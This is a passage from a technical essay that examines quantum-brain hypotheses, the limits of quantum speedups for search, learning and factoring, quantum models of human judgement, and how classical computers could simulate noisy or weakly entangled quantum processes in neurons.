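The argument works only if the spins were entangled, and the signal doesn't establish that. Ordinary water can produce similar signals, because each region of magnetised liquid exerts a weak magnetic force on the rest, and classical equations can describe this effect. Entanglement is also hard to achieve in a typical hospital scanner at body temperature, because the spins that point along the magnetic field outnumber those that point against it by only about one in 100,000, which leaves them almost completely random. Each heartbeat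 also moves blood and tissue, which alters what the scanner records, so the link with wakefulness could be real and still come from changes in circulation. A convincing demonstration would have to measure entanglement independently.

### What fast decoherence might leave behind

Most defenders of a quantum brain have argued for longer decoherence times. Pusuluk thinks a quantum effect can matter without lasting long. In his framework, a short-lived quantum state can produce an ordinary correlation between parts of a cell, and that correlation can keep influencing the cell after the quantum state is gone.

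Such a correlation is like that between two coins set to match. Suppose two sites in a molecule each hold a proton half of the time. Someone who examined only one site could not tell whether the two were independent or always matched, but the molecule could react differently in each case.

Pusuluk draws on his earlier model of an enzyme that changes shape as it binds its target. Protons spread across the hydrogen bonds between the two and create quantum correlations, which the change of shape distributes over more sites. The most favourable outcome did not require these correlations to last, since they could decay into classical ones and still lower the energy barrier to the reaction. He thinks such effects could most plausibly influence a neuron's electrical activity at its ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms enter and leave the cell. In one model he cites, a potassium ion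 spends about five nanoseconds in the narrowest part of a channel, and quantum tunnelling during that time might affect what later ions do.

The claim is much weaker than those of Orch OR. If Pusuluk is right, quantum processes would help set the conditions in which neurons work, which is closer to the chemical claim than to the speedup claim. He rejects large-scale quantum cognition and does not argue that the brain performs quantum computation. The correlations that remain in his framework are classical, and ordinary probabilities can describe them.

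Pusuluk does propose an effect that researchers could look for. Two patches of neural tissue might have the same voltage, ion balance and temperature after firing but recover at different rates because of hidden correlations. Sutter, in *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information*, opens his account for *Discover* magazine with two such neurons, one of which is ready to fire again before the other. Pusuluk presents this as a scenario to test, not an established mechanism, and wants more precise models before anyone attempts a decisive experiment. Such an experiment would be difficult to interpret because two neurons at the same voltage can differ in ordinary ways. More of the channels in one may still be recovering from the last impulse, or its ion pumps may be running faster. Experimenters would have to match or rule out these differences before attributing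 a gap in recovery time to quantum effects.

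## How much a quantum brain could gain, and whether people show it

If the brain contained a working quantum computer whose qubits survived long enough to run any quantum algorithm, how much it gained would depend on the task. Quantum computers have an enormous advantage on a few known problems and a modest one on many more, but nobody has identified any advantage for most of what people do every day.

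### Searching with Grover's algorithm

Many tasks are searches for something that is hard to find but easy to recognise, such as a winning move in chess or a proof of a theorem. Grover's algorithm applies to all such searches. It finds one marked entry among *N* in about (π/4)√*N* steps, whereas checking the entries one at a time takes *N*/2 steps on average.

The algorithm begins with all *N* entries in superposition, each with amplitude 1/√*N*. Each step flips the sign of the marked entry's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, so an amplitude below the average ends up the same distance above it. In a list of four, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Flipping the marked one to −1/2 lowers the average to 1/4. The reflection then takes the other three amplitudes from 1/2 to 0 and the marked one from −1/2 to 1, so a measurement is certain to give the marked entry after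 a single lookup. In a long list, each of the early steps adds only about 2/√*N* to the marked amplitude, so the number of steps grows with √*N*. The algorithm has to stop when the marked amplitude is near its peak, because further steps shrink it again.

No quantum algorithm can do much better. According to *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*, Bennett and colleagues had proved before Grover's work that every quantum search needs a number of steps proportional to √*N*. *Microstate Distinguishability, Quantum Complexity, and the Eigenstate Thermalization Hypothesis* (2020) outlines the proof, which compares a search of the real list with a search of a list that has no marked entry. The squared amplitudes of all *N* entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has an amplitude of about 1/√*N*. Marking that entry can change the quantum state by at most about 2/√*N* per lookup.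 After *k* lookups, the two searches differ by at most about 2*k*/√*N*, so the algorithm's output cannot distinguish the lists until *k* is comparable to √*N*.

Zalka went further in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* and proved that, for any number of lookups up to about (π/4)√*N*, no quantum algorithm has a better chance of finding the entry than Grover's. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (Dohotaru, 2008) gives a different proof of the same result.

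Zalka also showed that the best way to search a list with several quantum computers is to divide the list between them. This matters for the brain, which has tens of billions of neurons working at once. Splitting a list among *S* searchers makes a classical search *S* times faster but a quantum search only √*S* times faster. On a list of 10¹² entries, one quantum searcher needs about 640,000 times fewer steps than one classical searcher. With a million searchers of each kind, that advantage falls to about 640 times.

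### Why exponential speedups need special structure

Shor's algorithm gains far more than Grover's because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern. For example, to factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. The same method works for large numbers, with some retries, but the period can be extremely long, and nobody knows a fast classical way to find it.

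A quantum computer can put a huge range of powers in superposition and apply the quantum Fourier transform. The amplitudes then mostly cancel, except at values related to the period, and a measurement gives one of these values. An arbitrary list has no such pattern, and quantum search of such a list can gain at most a quadratic speedup, because Grover's algorithm has been proved optimal. Besides factoring, the best-known problems with exponential quantum speedups are computing discrete logarithms, which also matters in cryptography, and simulating quantum systems. None of these problems closely resembles everyday mental tasks such as recognising a face or planning a journey.

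NP-complete problems are closer to planning and puzzle-solving. A problem with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible solutions, and Grover's algorithm reduces the search to about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, the quadratic speedup that *On Grover's Search Algorithm from a Quantum Information Geometry Viewpoint* (2011) describes. With 100 choices, a quantum computer taking a million steps a second would still need about 28 years. A polynomial-time quantum algorithm would have to exploit some structure that these problems share, and nobody has found one that interference can use. This is the main reason researchers believe that BQP contains no NP-complete problem. Proving this would also settle whether classical computers can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, so a proof is unlikely soon.

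In *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?*, the physicist Göran Wendin bases much of his case against a quantum brain on this limit. He argues that even quantum computers cannot efficiently solve NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, so there is no good reason to explain the brain's abilities by treating it as a quantum processor. He thinks biological systems find approximate answers to such problems or solve only easy cases. For example, protein folding is NP-hard in principle, but evolution has kept proteins that fold quickly, and other molecules help them fold.

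Wendin states a widely held conjecture as fact. His argument works well against the claim that the brain needs quantum computation to solve NP-hard problems. But it doesn't show that a quantum brain would gain nothing, because quantum computers have a huge advantage at factoring, which is probably not NP-complete. Wendin himself allows that a quantum processor in the brain could speed up certain cognitive abilities.

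### When a faster classical machine wins

Counting steps favours the quantum brain if its steps are slower than those of a classical machine. If the brain takes *q* quantum steps a second and the machine makes *c* classical checks a second, the brain needs (π/4)√*N*/*q* seconds and the machine needs *N*/(2*c*) seconds on average. The machine is faster as long as

*N* < (π²/4)(*c*/*q*)².

If the brain ran 10⁶ quantum steps a second and the machine ran 10¹² classical checks a second, *c*/*q* would be a million. The classical search would be faster until *N* reached about 2.5 × 10¹², where both searches would take 1.2 seconds.

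These rates are assumptions. Nobody has observed a quantum computing step in a brain, and a million a second is generous compared with neurons, which rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. A rate of 10¹² checks a second is reasonable for very simple checks run on many processors, but evaluating a chess position or a step in a proof takes much longer. Because the formula squares the ratio of the two speeds, making either the brain or the computer ten times faster changes the break-even point by a factor of 100.

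| Quantum steps per second | Classical checks per second | Classical search is faster up to | Time for either search at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹² entries | 1.2 seconds |
| 10³ | 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ entries | 14 days |
| 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ entries | 21 minutes |
| 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁶ entries | 1.2 milliseconds |
| 10⁹ | 10¹² | 2.5 × 10⁶ entries | 1.2 microseconds |

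Above the break-even point, the quantum brain searches faster than the machine. In one minute, at the rates in the first row, it could search a list about 50 times as long as the machine could.

However, the formula assumes that the superposition lasts for the whole search. Suppose it lasts only 10⁻⁴ seconds, the upper end of the estimate by Hagan and colleagues for the shapes of tubulin. The brain could then take 100 steps before restarting, enough to search about 16,000 entries. It would search about 160 million entries a second, while the machine checked 10¹². The brain would never catch up, however long the list, because frequent restarts reduce the quadratic speedup to a constant one.

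Exponential speedups can also be useless on small problems. In *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006) compare a method that takes 9,000*n*⁷ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ. The first method is slower for every input size *n* up to 53, and they think that range may cover all the inputs people normally deal with. They chose these numbers as an illustration, and a real quantum algorithm could become the faster method at a much smaller size. Still, anyone who says that the brain benefits from an exponential speedup has to show that the brain works on problems large enough for the speedup to matter.

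### Learning from examples

People acquire most of their abilities by learning, so a quantum brain might gain more from learning faster than from searching faster. In the standard mathematical model of learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner sees labelled examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule must have an error rate of at most ε on examples from the same distribution.

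The number of examples needed depends on how varied the possible rules are. Their VC dimension, *d*, is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that divide a flat surface with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3, because lines can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four. A classical learner needs a number of examples proportional to

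*d*/ε + log(1/δ)/ε.

Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, studied learners that receive quantum examples. A quantum example is a superposition of all the labelled examples, each with an amplitude equal to the square root of its probability. They proved that if the learner has to succeed for every distribution, quantum examples reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, even when the labels don't follow any of the possible rules exactly.

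Their simpler argument uses a distribution in which one uninformative example appears with probability 1 − 4ε and *d* informative examples share the remaining 4ε. To reach an error rate of ε, the learner must know the labels of about three quarters of the informative examples, which takes a number of bits proportional to *d*. A classical example provides only about ε bits on average, so the learner needs about *d*/ε examples. A quantum example can provide more, but only by a logarithmic factor. Arunachalam and de Wolf then used a more precise method to show that quantum examples don't allow even this logarithmic saving in the total number needed.

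The theorem allows quantum gains in some cases, such as when every possible example is equally likely. Suppose a lamp is connected to 100 switches and is on whenever an odd number of switches in some hidden group are up. A classical learner who sees random settings needs about 100 examples to identify the group, but a quantum learner can identify it from a single quantum example with probability 1/2. This advantage shrinks quickly as the distribution of examples becomes less uniform.

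The theorem also concerns the number of examples, not the time needed to process them. Arunachalam and de Wolf cite Servedio and Gortler's result that a quantum computer can learn a certain set of rules from classical examples in polynomial time, while a classical computer could do so only if it could quickly factor certain large numbers. This exception is more relevant to the brain because it doesn't require quantum examples, but the rules were chosen for their connection with factoring, and people have no known talent for learning such rules.

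Oliveira (2026), in *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime*, proved that quantum learners can be much faster than classical ones, without relying on any unproved assumption about factoring. The proof requires quantum examples and a uniform distribution, and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. In one version, a single quantum example gives the learner a 53% chance of finding a rule that beats guessing by at least 2⁻ⁿᐟ²/1,000, where *n* is the number of yes-or-no features. With 20 features, that means an accuracy of only about 50.0001%. A classical learner needs on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² queries to do the same with a better than even chance. A similar gap may exist at useful levels of accuracy, but Oliveira showed that proving it would also prove that NP is not contained in BPP, which would be a major breakthrough.

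### Classical senses and quantum memory

A brain can use quantum examples only if it has a source of them. In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) point out that nearly all the information people receive through their senses is classical, as are the effects of their actions. The eye may be able to detect single photons, but neurons pass the signal on as electrical pulses.

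The brain might instead turn stored memories into a quantum state. Since *n* qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, a few dozen could have enough to encode a lifetime of experience. But entering a billion unrelated facts one by one takes a billion steps, which can use up all the time that a quantum algorithm would save. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) explains that many claimed exponential speedups in quantum learning assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM) that can load a large dataset into the amplitudes very quickly. The known proposals for quantum computation in the brain don't include a QRAM.

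*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) reports a result that avoids this problem. A small quantum computer can process classical samples as they arrive, without storing the whole dataset. For a problem of size *N*, its memory needs grow only as a power of log *N*. A classical machine with the same performance needs either exponentially more memory or far more samples and time. The result covers tasks such as classification and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about computational complexity.

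A brain with classical senses could in principle have this advantage, but it would have to keep its quantum state intact while the data came in, which for much of human learning takes months or years. A classical AI could also compensate with more memory. Exponentially more memory than a power of log *N* is roughly a power of *N*, and computers can often provide that much because they can store vast amounts of data. The advantage would keep AI from matching people only if human learning involved problems too large for any practical amount of memory.

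### Tasks that people do badly

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that human brains are extremely inefficient at factoring and the other tasks with known quantum speedups, though one might expect a brain that ran quantum algorithms to be unusually good at them. If solving such problems quickly had helped people's ancestors survive, evolution would have made brains better at them, with or without quantum effects.

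They acknowledge that many tasks with quantum speedups remain undiscovered, but think the same reasoning probably applies to those tasks. That extension is the weakest part of the argument. People's poor performance at factoring is evidence only about factoring and similar tasks. An undiscovered quantum speedup might apply to something people do well, such as understanding speech, and nobody can test for that without knowing what the speedup is.

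Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard make another evolutionary argument that avoids this difficulty. Evolution builds complex organs in small steps, each of which has to be useful. A flap of skin that helps an animal glide can gradually become a wing, but a partly evolved quantum computer may be useless. A defender of the quantum brain would need to describe useful intermediate stages. Fisher's nuclear spins might be a starting point, since they could slightly alter how neurons fire without performing any computation, but evolution would still need many more steps to get from there to an algorithm.

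Litt and colleagues accept that the brain's chemistry is quantum, but they think this is no more relevant to explaining thought than the atomic bonds in feathers are to explaining bird flight. They note that measuring when neurons fire to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in the signals, so quantum events much shorter than that should average out as noise. This reasoning assumes short decoherence times, which defenders of Orch OR dispute.

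Error correction is a problem even for a brain with longer-lasting qubits. Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking the majority value, but quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown qubit to be copied. Engineers work around this with complicated arrangements of entangled qubits and joint measurements, which Litt and colleagues think are unlikely to have evolved. They also object that microtubules are found throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, and ask whether carrots perform quantum computation too. That objection is less convincing, because plants also have ion channels, which neurons clearly use for something carrots don't do.

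### An experiment on search and factoring

In *Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures* (2023), van Valkenhoef, Schuman and Walther tried to measure the brain's efficiency without assuming anything about how it works. They gave people the same task at different sizes and compared the increase in solving time with the increase expected for different kinds of computer.

The 94 participants were aged 17 to 61, and most completed 150 to 200 searches. They had to find a smiley face made of 7 × 7 black and white dots in a scrambled background of similar dots. The grids ranged from 20 × 20 to 565 × 565 dots. In a baseline task, the face had a different colour and participants could see it immediately. The researchers subtracted the baseline time to remove response time.

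A grid *n* dots wide has roughly *n*² places where the face could be. Checking them one at a time takes on the order of *n*² steps, while Grover's algorithm takes on the order of *n*. The researchers counted each 100 milliseconds as one step because visual perception takes about that long. All the results fell below the *n*² curve. The fastest six participants mostly stayed below the *n* curve, while the slowest ten came closer to *n*². The same person's times also varied widely on grids of similar size. Participants said they sometimes saw the face at once and sometimes had to scan the whole grid.

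The fastest people therefore seemed to match a quantum search, but so did a simple classical model. The model was neuromorphic, meaning its neuron-like units worked in parallel. Each filter connected 49 input neurons, one for each dot in the face, to an output neuron that fired only if the whole pattern was present. Many overlapping filters examined a field of view *f* dots wide in a single step, and the field of view then moved across the grid, so the full search took about *n*²/*f*² steps. With a field of view about 20 dots wide and some random errors, the model agreed fairly well with the human results, although the researchers describe the match only as qualitative.

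The quantum and classical explanations are hard to tell apart at the grid sizes tested. In the largest grid, a classical search with a field of view 20 dots wide would cover everything in about 800 steps and find the face after about 400 on average, while Grover's algorithm would need about 440. The quantum algorithm would need far fewer steps than the classical search on much larger grids, but nobody tested people on those.

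Van Valkenhoef and colleagues conclude that quantum processing has no practical advantage over neuromorphic processing for this task at human scales. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out quantum processing in the brain, because different mechanisms can produce the same search times. The comparison also depends on the length of a step. If the researchers had chosen 10 milliseconds instead of 100, all the benchmark curves would have been a tenth as high. Participants also worked from small grids to large ones, so practice and tiredness may have affected how their search times grew with grid size. A brain that used quantum effects for memory or reasoning might still search a picture classically.

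The researchers also tested factoring, where a quantum computer would have a much larger advantage. They asked four expert mental calculators from the Mental Calculation World Cup to factor products of two primes, up to seven digits long, without writing anything down. Some of the experts went through lists of primes they had memorised, while others looked for perfect squares or waited for an answer to occur to them. Their times had no clear relationship with the size of the number, though there were hints of a relationship with the size of the smaller factor. The researchers drew no firm conclusions from so few people using such different methods.

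Seven-digit numbers are too small for factoring them to reveal a quantum speedup. The smaller factor can't be greater than 3,162, and there are only 446 primes up to that point. Someone who had memorised them could find the factor by trying each in turn.

The paper also misstates how long factoring takes. It gives the time for Shor's algorithm as O(log *n*), where *n* is the number to be factored. Since the number of digits is proportional to log *n*, this would mean that doubling the digits only doubled the time. With standard methods of arithmetic, the time grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, so doubling the digits increases it about eightfold. The paper also says that the best known classical algorithms take exponential time, but the time for the best of them grows more slowly than that, though faster than any polynomial. The quantum speedup is still enormous for large numbers.

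### Quantum models of human judgement

Fisher uses "quantum cognition" for effects of nuclear spins on neurons, but psychologists apply the term to models that use the mathematics of quantum probability to describe how people make judgements. These models don't require quantum hardware in the brain.

*Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (Widdows, Rani and Pothos, 2023) discusses a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Of those asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was honest, compared with 57% of those asked about Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. If the people who believe Clinton is honest form a fixed set, asking about Gore first should not change its size.

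A quantum model represents a person's opinion as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the square of the cosine of the angle between them, and giving the answer turns the arrow to point in that direction. For example, suppose the arrow is 60° from "yes" on Clinton, and "yes" on Gore lies halfway between them. If asked about Clinton first, the person has a 25% chance of saying yes. If asked about Gore first, the person has a 75% chance of saying yes, and after that answer a 75% chance of saying yes on Clinton. The person has a 25% chance of saying no on Gore, and after that answer a 25% chance of saying yes on Clinton. The total probability of a yes on Clinton is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

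Similar models deal with choices under uncertainty. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other. On average across many experiments, 82% of people betray a partner who they know has betrayed them, and 72% betray one who they know has cooperated. When they don't know what the partner has done, only 64% betray. Classical probability requires the last figure to lie between the other two if knowing the partner's choice changes nothing else about how people decide. A quantum model can produce a figure outside that range by adding an interference term.

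Widdows and colleagues implemented models like these on an 11-qubit quantum computer, but they state that they are not claiming the brain uses qubits. They add that a modest classical computer can easily simulate all their circuits. Tresp, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes or Heisenberg*, also stress that the field doesn't assume microscopic quantum processes in the brain.

The survey results also have an ordinary explanation. Someone who has just been thinking about Gore may judge Clinton differently, and any classical program with a memory can change its state after answering a question. The results count against the idea that people hold fixed opinions that questions simply reveal, but a brain can be classical without holding fixed opinions. Quantum models are also very flexible. Widdows and colleagues note that the number of possible interference terms grows exponentially as a model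 includes more events, so a good fit to the data may be weak evidence for a large model.

*Simulating Cognition with Quantum Computers* (Wang, Smith and Sun, 2019) makes the much stronger claim that the brain is a quantum computer and that human cognition involves mathematical structures beyond the power of classical computation. The main one is non-commutativity, which means that the order of two operations affects the result. But classical computers can handle this. Doubling a number and then adding one gives a different result from adding one and then doubling, and a pocket calculator can do both. Quantum theory represents non-commuting quantities with matrices, which ordinary computers routinely multiply.

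Wang and colleagues' main example is the gambler's fallacy. After a fair coin lands heads, people tend to put the chance of tails on the next toss at about 60% instead of 50%. They connect this with waiting times. Two heads in a row take six tosses on average, but a head followed by a tail takes only four. They suggest that thinking about whether two tosses will match entangles them in the mind, which can lead to the fallacy. But ordinary probability already explains the waiting times. Someone waiting for two heads loses all progress when a tail follows a head, whereas someone waiting for a head and then a tail loses nothing when another head comes up.

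They suggest that quantum-like behaviour could emerge from networks of neurons, and don't propose any quantum process at the level of atoms or molecules. In support, they cite an earlier study in which they and others trained a simulated neural network on random coin tosses. Some of its units came to respond to repetitions and others to alternations, in a ratio of about 0.7 to 1, which they link to the difference in waiting times. They conclude that the network had learned a tendency towards the gambler's fallacy much like people's. But the network is an ordinary classical program, so the result is evidence that a classical computer can reproduce this feature of human judgement.

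## Simulating the quantum process on a classical computer

If the brain runs a quantum computation, the most direct algorithmic workaround is to simulate it on a classical computer. The time and memory this takes depend on which operations the qubits undergo, how entangled they become and how much noise disturbs them.

### Storing every amplitude

The simplest method keeps all 2ⁿ amplitudes of *n* qubits in memory and updates them after every operation. Each amplitude is a complex number that takes 16 bytes at standard precision. Thirty qubits need about 17 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Forty need 18 terabytes, and fifty need 18 petabytes, roughly the memory of one of the largest supercomputers. A hundred qubits would need 2 × 10³¹ bytes, far more than all the computer storage in the world.

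When Google tested a 53-qubit chip in 2019, its researchers could simulate the full quantum state only for circuits of up to 43 qubits. The largest simulation used about 100,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory, according to Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*. A simulation can save memory by adding up the routes to an outcome one at a time, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of operations.

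The proposed brain mechanisms would quickly exceed these limits. Nine of Fisher's Posner molecules, with six phosphorus spins each, have 54 qubits, and storing their state would take 288 petabytes. In Hagan and colleagues' example of a billion tubulins, the number of amplitudes has about 300 million digits.

Particles that move around are even harder to simulate. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, wrote that each particle adds three dimensions to the equation. On a grid with 100 points in each direction, one particle needs a million values, two need 10¹² and ten need 10⁶⁰. Physicists therefore use drastic approximations. The commenter thought it unclear when these work, but added that the brain is far simpler than an arbitrary quantum system of 10²⁵ atoms.

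A classical simulation of n qubits needs all 2ⁿ amplitudes only if their state has no shorter description. Many states have one, including some that are highly entangled.

### Restricted operations

The Gottesman–Knill theorem shows that a classical computer can simulate a quantum circuit in polynomial time if the circuit uses only Clifford gates and every qubit starts as a 0 or a 1. Clifford gates are a restricted set of quantum operations. They include one that turns a 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, one that flips a qubit if another is 1, and one that multiplies the amplitude of 1 by the imaginary number *i*. The theorem holds even though these gates can entangle any number of qubits.

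The simulation stores a list of checks, which are measurements whose results are certain, instead of amplitudes. For example, the qubits of an entangled pair with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11 match when measured directly, and they also match when each goes through the coin-toss operation first. No other state of two qubits passes both checks, so they describe the pair completely. Describing *n* qubits takes *n* checks of 2*n* + 1 bits each, and every Clifford gate changes the checks by a simple rule. The checks for fifty qubits take up 5,050 bits, or about 630 bytes, instead of the 18 petabytes needed to store the amplitudes.

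Adding one suitable operation from outside the set makes it possible to run any quantum algorithm. The amount of computation that known simulation methods need then grows exponentially with the number of times the circuit uses that operation, so a classical computer can still simulate circuits that use it only a few times.

There is no reason to expect a brain to use only Clifford gates. Nuclear spins, for example, can rotate through angles that those gates don't include. The Gottesman–Knill theorem is still useful because it shows that entanglement alone doesn't make a process hard to simulate, so finding large-scale entanglement in neurons wouldn't by itself show that the process is too hard for a classical computer to simulate.

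### Limited entanglement

A tensor network stores a quantum state as a set of small linked tables, usually one for each qubit. The simplest kind, a matrix product state, arranges the tables in a chain. For a cut at any point in the chain, the state can be written as a sum of terms that each combine a state of the left part with a state of the right part. The number of terms needed is the bond dimension, χ. Unentangled qubits need one term, and the matched pair above needs two.

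Storing the chain takes about 2*n*χ² numbers for *n* qubits with bond dimension χ, and the time to process each table grows as χ³. A hundred qubits with a bond dimension of 1,000 fit into 3.2 gigabytes. But each additional entangled pair split by the cut doubles χ, which can reach 2ⁿᐟ². Kshetrimayum and colleagues cite a calculation on 1,024 cores of specialised AI chips that reached a bond dimension of 65,536, which is enough for any state of 32 qubits or for much longer chains with less entanglement.

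Flat grids of qubits are harder to simulate than chains. A chain can snake back and forth across a grid, but then many neighbouring qubits end up far apart in the chain. A network with the shape of the grid avoids this, but the computing time can grow as the 13th power of the bond dimension. Doubling the bond dimension makes the calculation about 8 times as long for a chain and up to 8,192 times as long for a grid. Belief propagation, a popular shortcut, summarises the surroundings of each table in short messages from its neighbours. It is exact if the network has no loops, and tends to fail when strong correlations run around many loops.

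A microtubule is a long tube only 13 columns wide, which is a convenient shape for these methods. The computation needed for a matrix product state grows exponentially with a tube's circumference but not necessarily with its length. If each of the 13 dimers along a cut around the tube contributed one entangled pair, the bond dimension would be 2¹³, or 8,192, an eighth of the record. This estimate assumes that entanglement stays close to the cut. A microtubule running a general quantum algorithm could entangle dimers along its whole length, and the bond dimension would then be far too large.

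Neural networks can also describe a quantum state compactly. The network takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns that string's amplitude, so a few million weights can replace 2ⁿ stored numbers. Researchers adjust the weights until the amplitudes fit the equations of the quantum system. Unlike training a network to imitate what a quantum process achieves, this requires knowing and following the physics. Neural networks can compactly describe some highly entangled states that matrix product states cannot, but training isn't guaranteed to find the right weights. They performed poorly in two of the hardest recent tests, D-Wave's experiment with slowly changing magnets and Google's Quantum Echoes.

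### How noise makes simulation easier

Noise weakens correlations among many qubits much more than correlations among a few. If the noise rate is γ per qubit per step, the strength of a correlation among *w* qubits is multiplied by e^(−γ*w*) at each step. At a rate of 1%, a correlation among 10 qubits keeps about 90% of its strength after one step, while a correlation among 1,000 qubits keeps less than 0.005%.

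A classical simulation can therefore track the correlations among a few qubits and ignore those among many. A hundred qubits have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible correlations, but only 4.4 million of them involve three qubits or fewer. The hard part is proving that the ignored correlations, though individually tiny, don't add up to something important.

Quantum computers can fight noise with error correction, which needs a supply of fresh qubits in a known state to absorb the disorder that noise introduces. In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved that if all the qubits are present from the start and no fresh ones arrive, a quantum circuit must have a size exponential in its number of steps, or its output will be almost pure noise.

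The proof tracks the total information in the system. Reversible operations can move information but can't create it, and each round of noise removes a fixed fraction. If a system starts with a billion qubits and loses 1% of its information at each step, less than one bit is left after about 2,060 steps. A system that starts with a million qubits reaches that point after about 1,375 steps, so a thousand times as many qubits adds fewer than 700 steps.

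The theorem depends on its assumptions, as its discoverers stressed. If fresh qubits can enter during the computation, the limit disappears. The type of noise matters too. Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim (2013), in *Quantum Refrigerator*, found three cases for weak noise and no outside supply:

- Noise that pushes every qubit towards complete randomness allows a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the number of qubits.
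- Noise that destroys superpositions but leaves definite 0s and 1s alone allows a polynomial number of steps, because qubits set aside as 0s stay fresh until needed.
- Noise that pushes qubits towards a particular state, as when an atom loses energy and settles down, allows an exponential number of steps. The noise itself cools used qubits, which the computer can then recycle.

A warm brain seems closest to the first case if its qubits are nuclear spins. In the Earth's magnetic field at body temperature, phosphorus spins pointing one way outnumber those pointing the other way by less than one in ten billion. Contact with the surroundings would leave the spins almost perfectly random, and it would take more than 10²⁰ of them to concentrate the remaining order into one clean spin.

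But in Fisher's proposal, an enzyme would keep supplying fresh entangled pairs of spins, using chemical energy from the cell. Living tissue takes in energy and gives off heat, so the assumption of no fresh qubits may well be false for a brain. Even with fresh qubits, the brain would need a way to detect and repair errors, and nobody has found a biological process that does this.

### Polynomial-time algorithms for noisy circuits

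Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues found a limit on how long a noisy quantum computer can do anything useful. More recent work shows how a classical computer can reproduce what the quantum computer does before it reaches that limit.

*A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (Aharonov, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for simulating circuits of randomly chosen operations with a constant noise rate, γ. No statistical test could reliably distinguish its outputs from those of the noisy quantum computer. The algorithm requires the operations to be random, so that the errors from ignoring some correlations cancel on average, and the output to be spread fairly evenly over many possible results. A brain would probably fail both conditions if it computed anything useful, since evolution would have selected its operations and a useful algorithm concentrates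 its output on good answers. The algorithm is also impractical, because its running time is a polynomial with an exponent on the order of 1/γ.

*A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* (Schuster, Yin and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for random gates. Its method predicts the average result of a measurement for any noisy circuit, with a small error for most starting states. If noise affects every qubit at every step, the method takes polynomial time for a large class of measurements. If noise affects qubits only when an operation acts on them, the method takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

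Molecules in a cell are jostled even when they aren't taking part in a computation, so the more favourable noise model suits the brain. The restriction to most starting states is more of a problem. It is needed because error correction requires some qubits to start in a particular state, which a randomly chosen starting state almost never provides. A brain without error correction could still happen to use one of the starting states the method doesn't cover. The method does work for a single fixed starting state if that state is highly random, as nuclear spins in warm tissue normally are. Fisher's enzyme would again be the exception, because it prepares spins that are not random.

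Polynomial time can also be very long. For the simplest measurements, the guaranteed running time includes 1/ε raised to a power proportional to log(1/γ)/γ², where ε is the permitted error and γ is the noise rate. That expression is about 3 when the noise rate is 50%, but about 46,000 when it is 1%. The guarantee is useful if the brain is very noisy but has no practical value if noise is fairly low, although the same approach may run much faster than the proof guarantees.

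*A polynomial-time classical sampler for noisy quantum circuits from statistical mechanics* (Nelson, Rajakumar and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on starting states for circuits in which only neighbouring qubits interact. It assumes that every qubit has the same randomising noise and that no operations reset qubits or otherwise remove disorder. Under these conditions, a classical computer can sample the output in polynomial time once the circuit has more than about (1/*p*) log(1/*p*) steps, where *p* is the noise rate. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of qubits.

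This is because noise adds disorder throughout a region's volume, but disorder can leave only through the boundary, which grows more slowly than the volume. Tubulin dimers sit in a fixed lattice and would mainly influence their neighbours, so the result could apply to microtubules if the cell did nothing to remove disorder from them. It is less relevant to Posner molecules, which drift through the cell and can carry entanglement to distant places.

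### How many steps a microtubule could take

The table combines the disputed decoherence estimates for microtubules with the assumption that tubulin can switch shape once every 10⁻⁷ seconds.

| Coherence time | Basis of the estimate | Steps before coherence is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹³ s | Tegmark's travelling kink | 0.000001 |
| 10⁻⁹ s | Formula of Hagan and colleagues with a separation of 0.2 nm | 0.01 |
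| 10⁻⁴ s | Hagan and colleagues' estimate for tubulin shapes | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹ s | The same with a protective actin gel | 1,000,000 |

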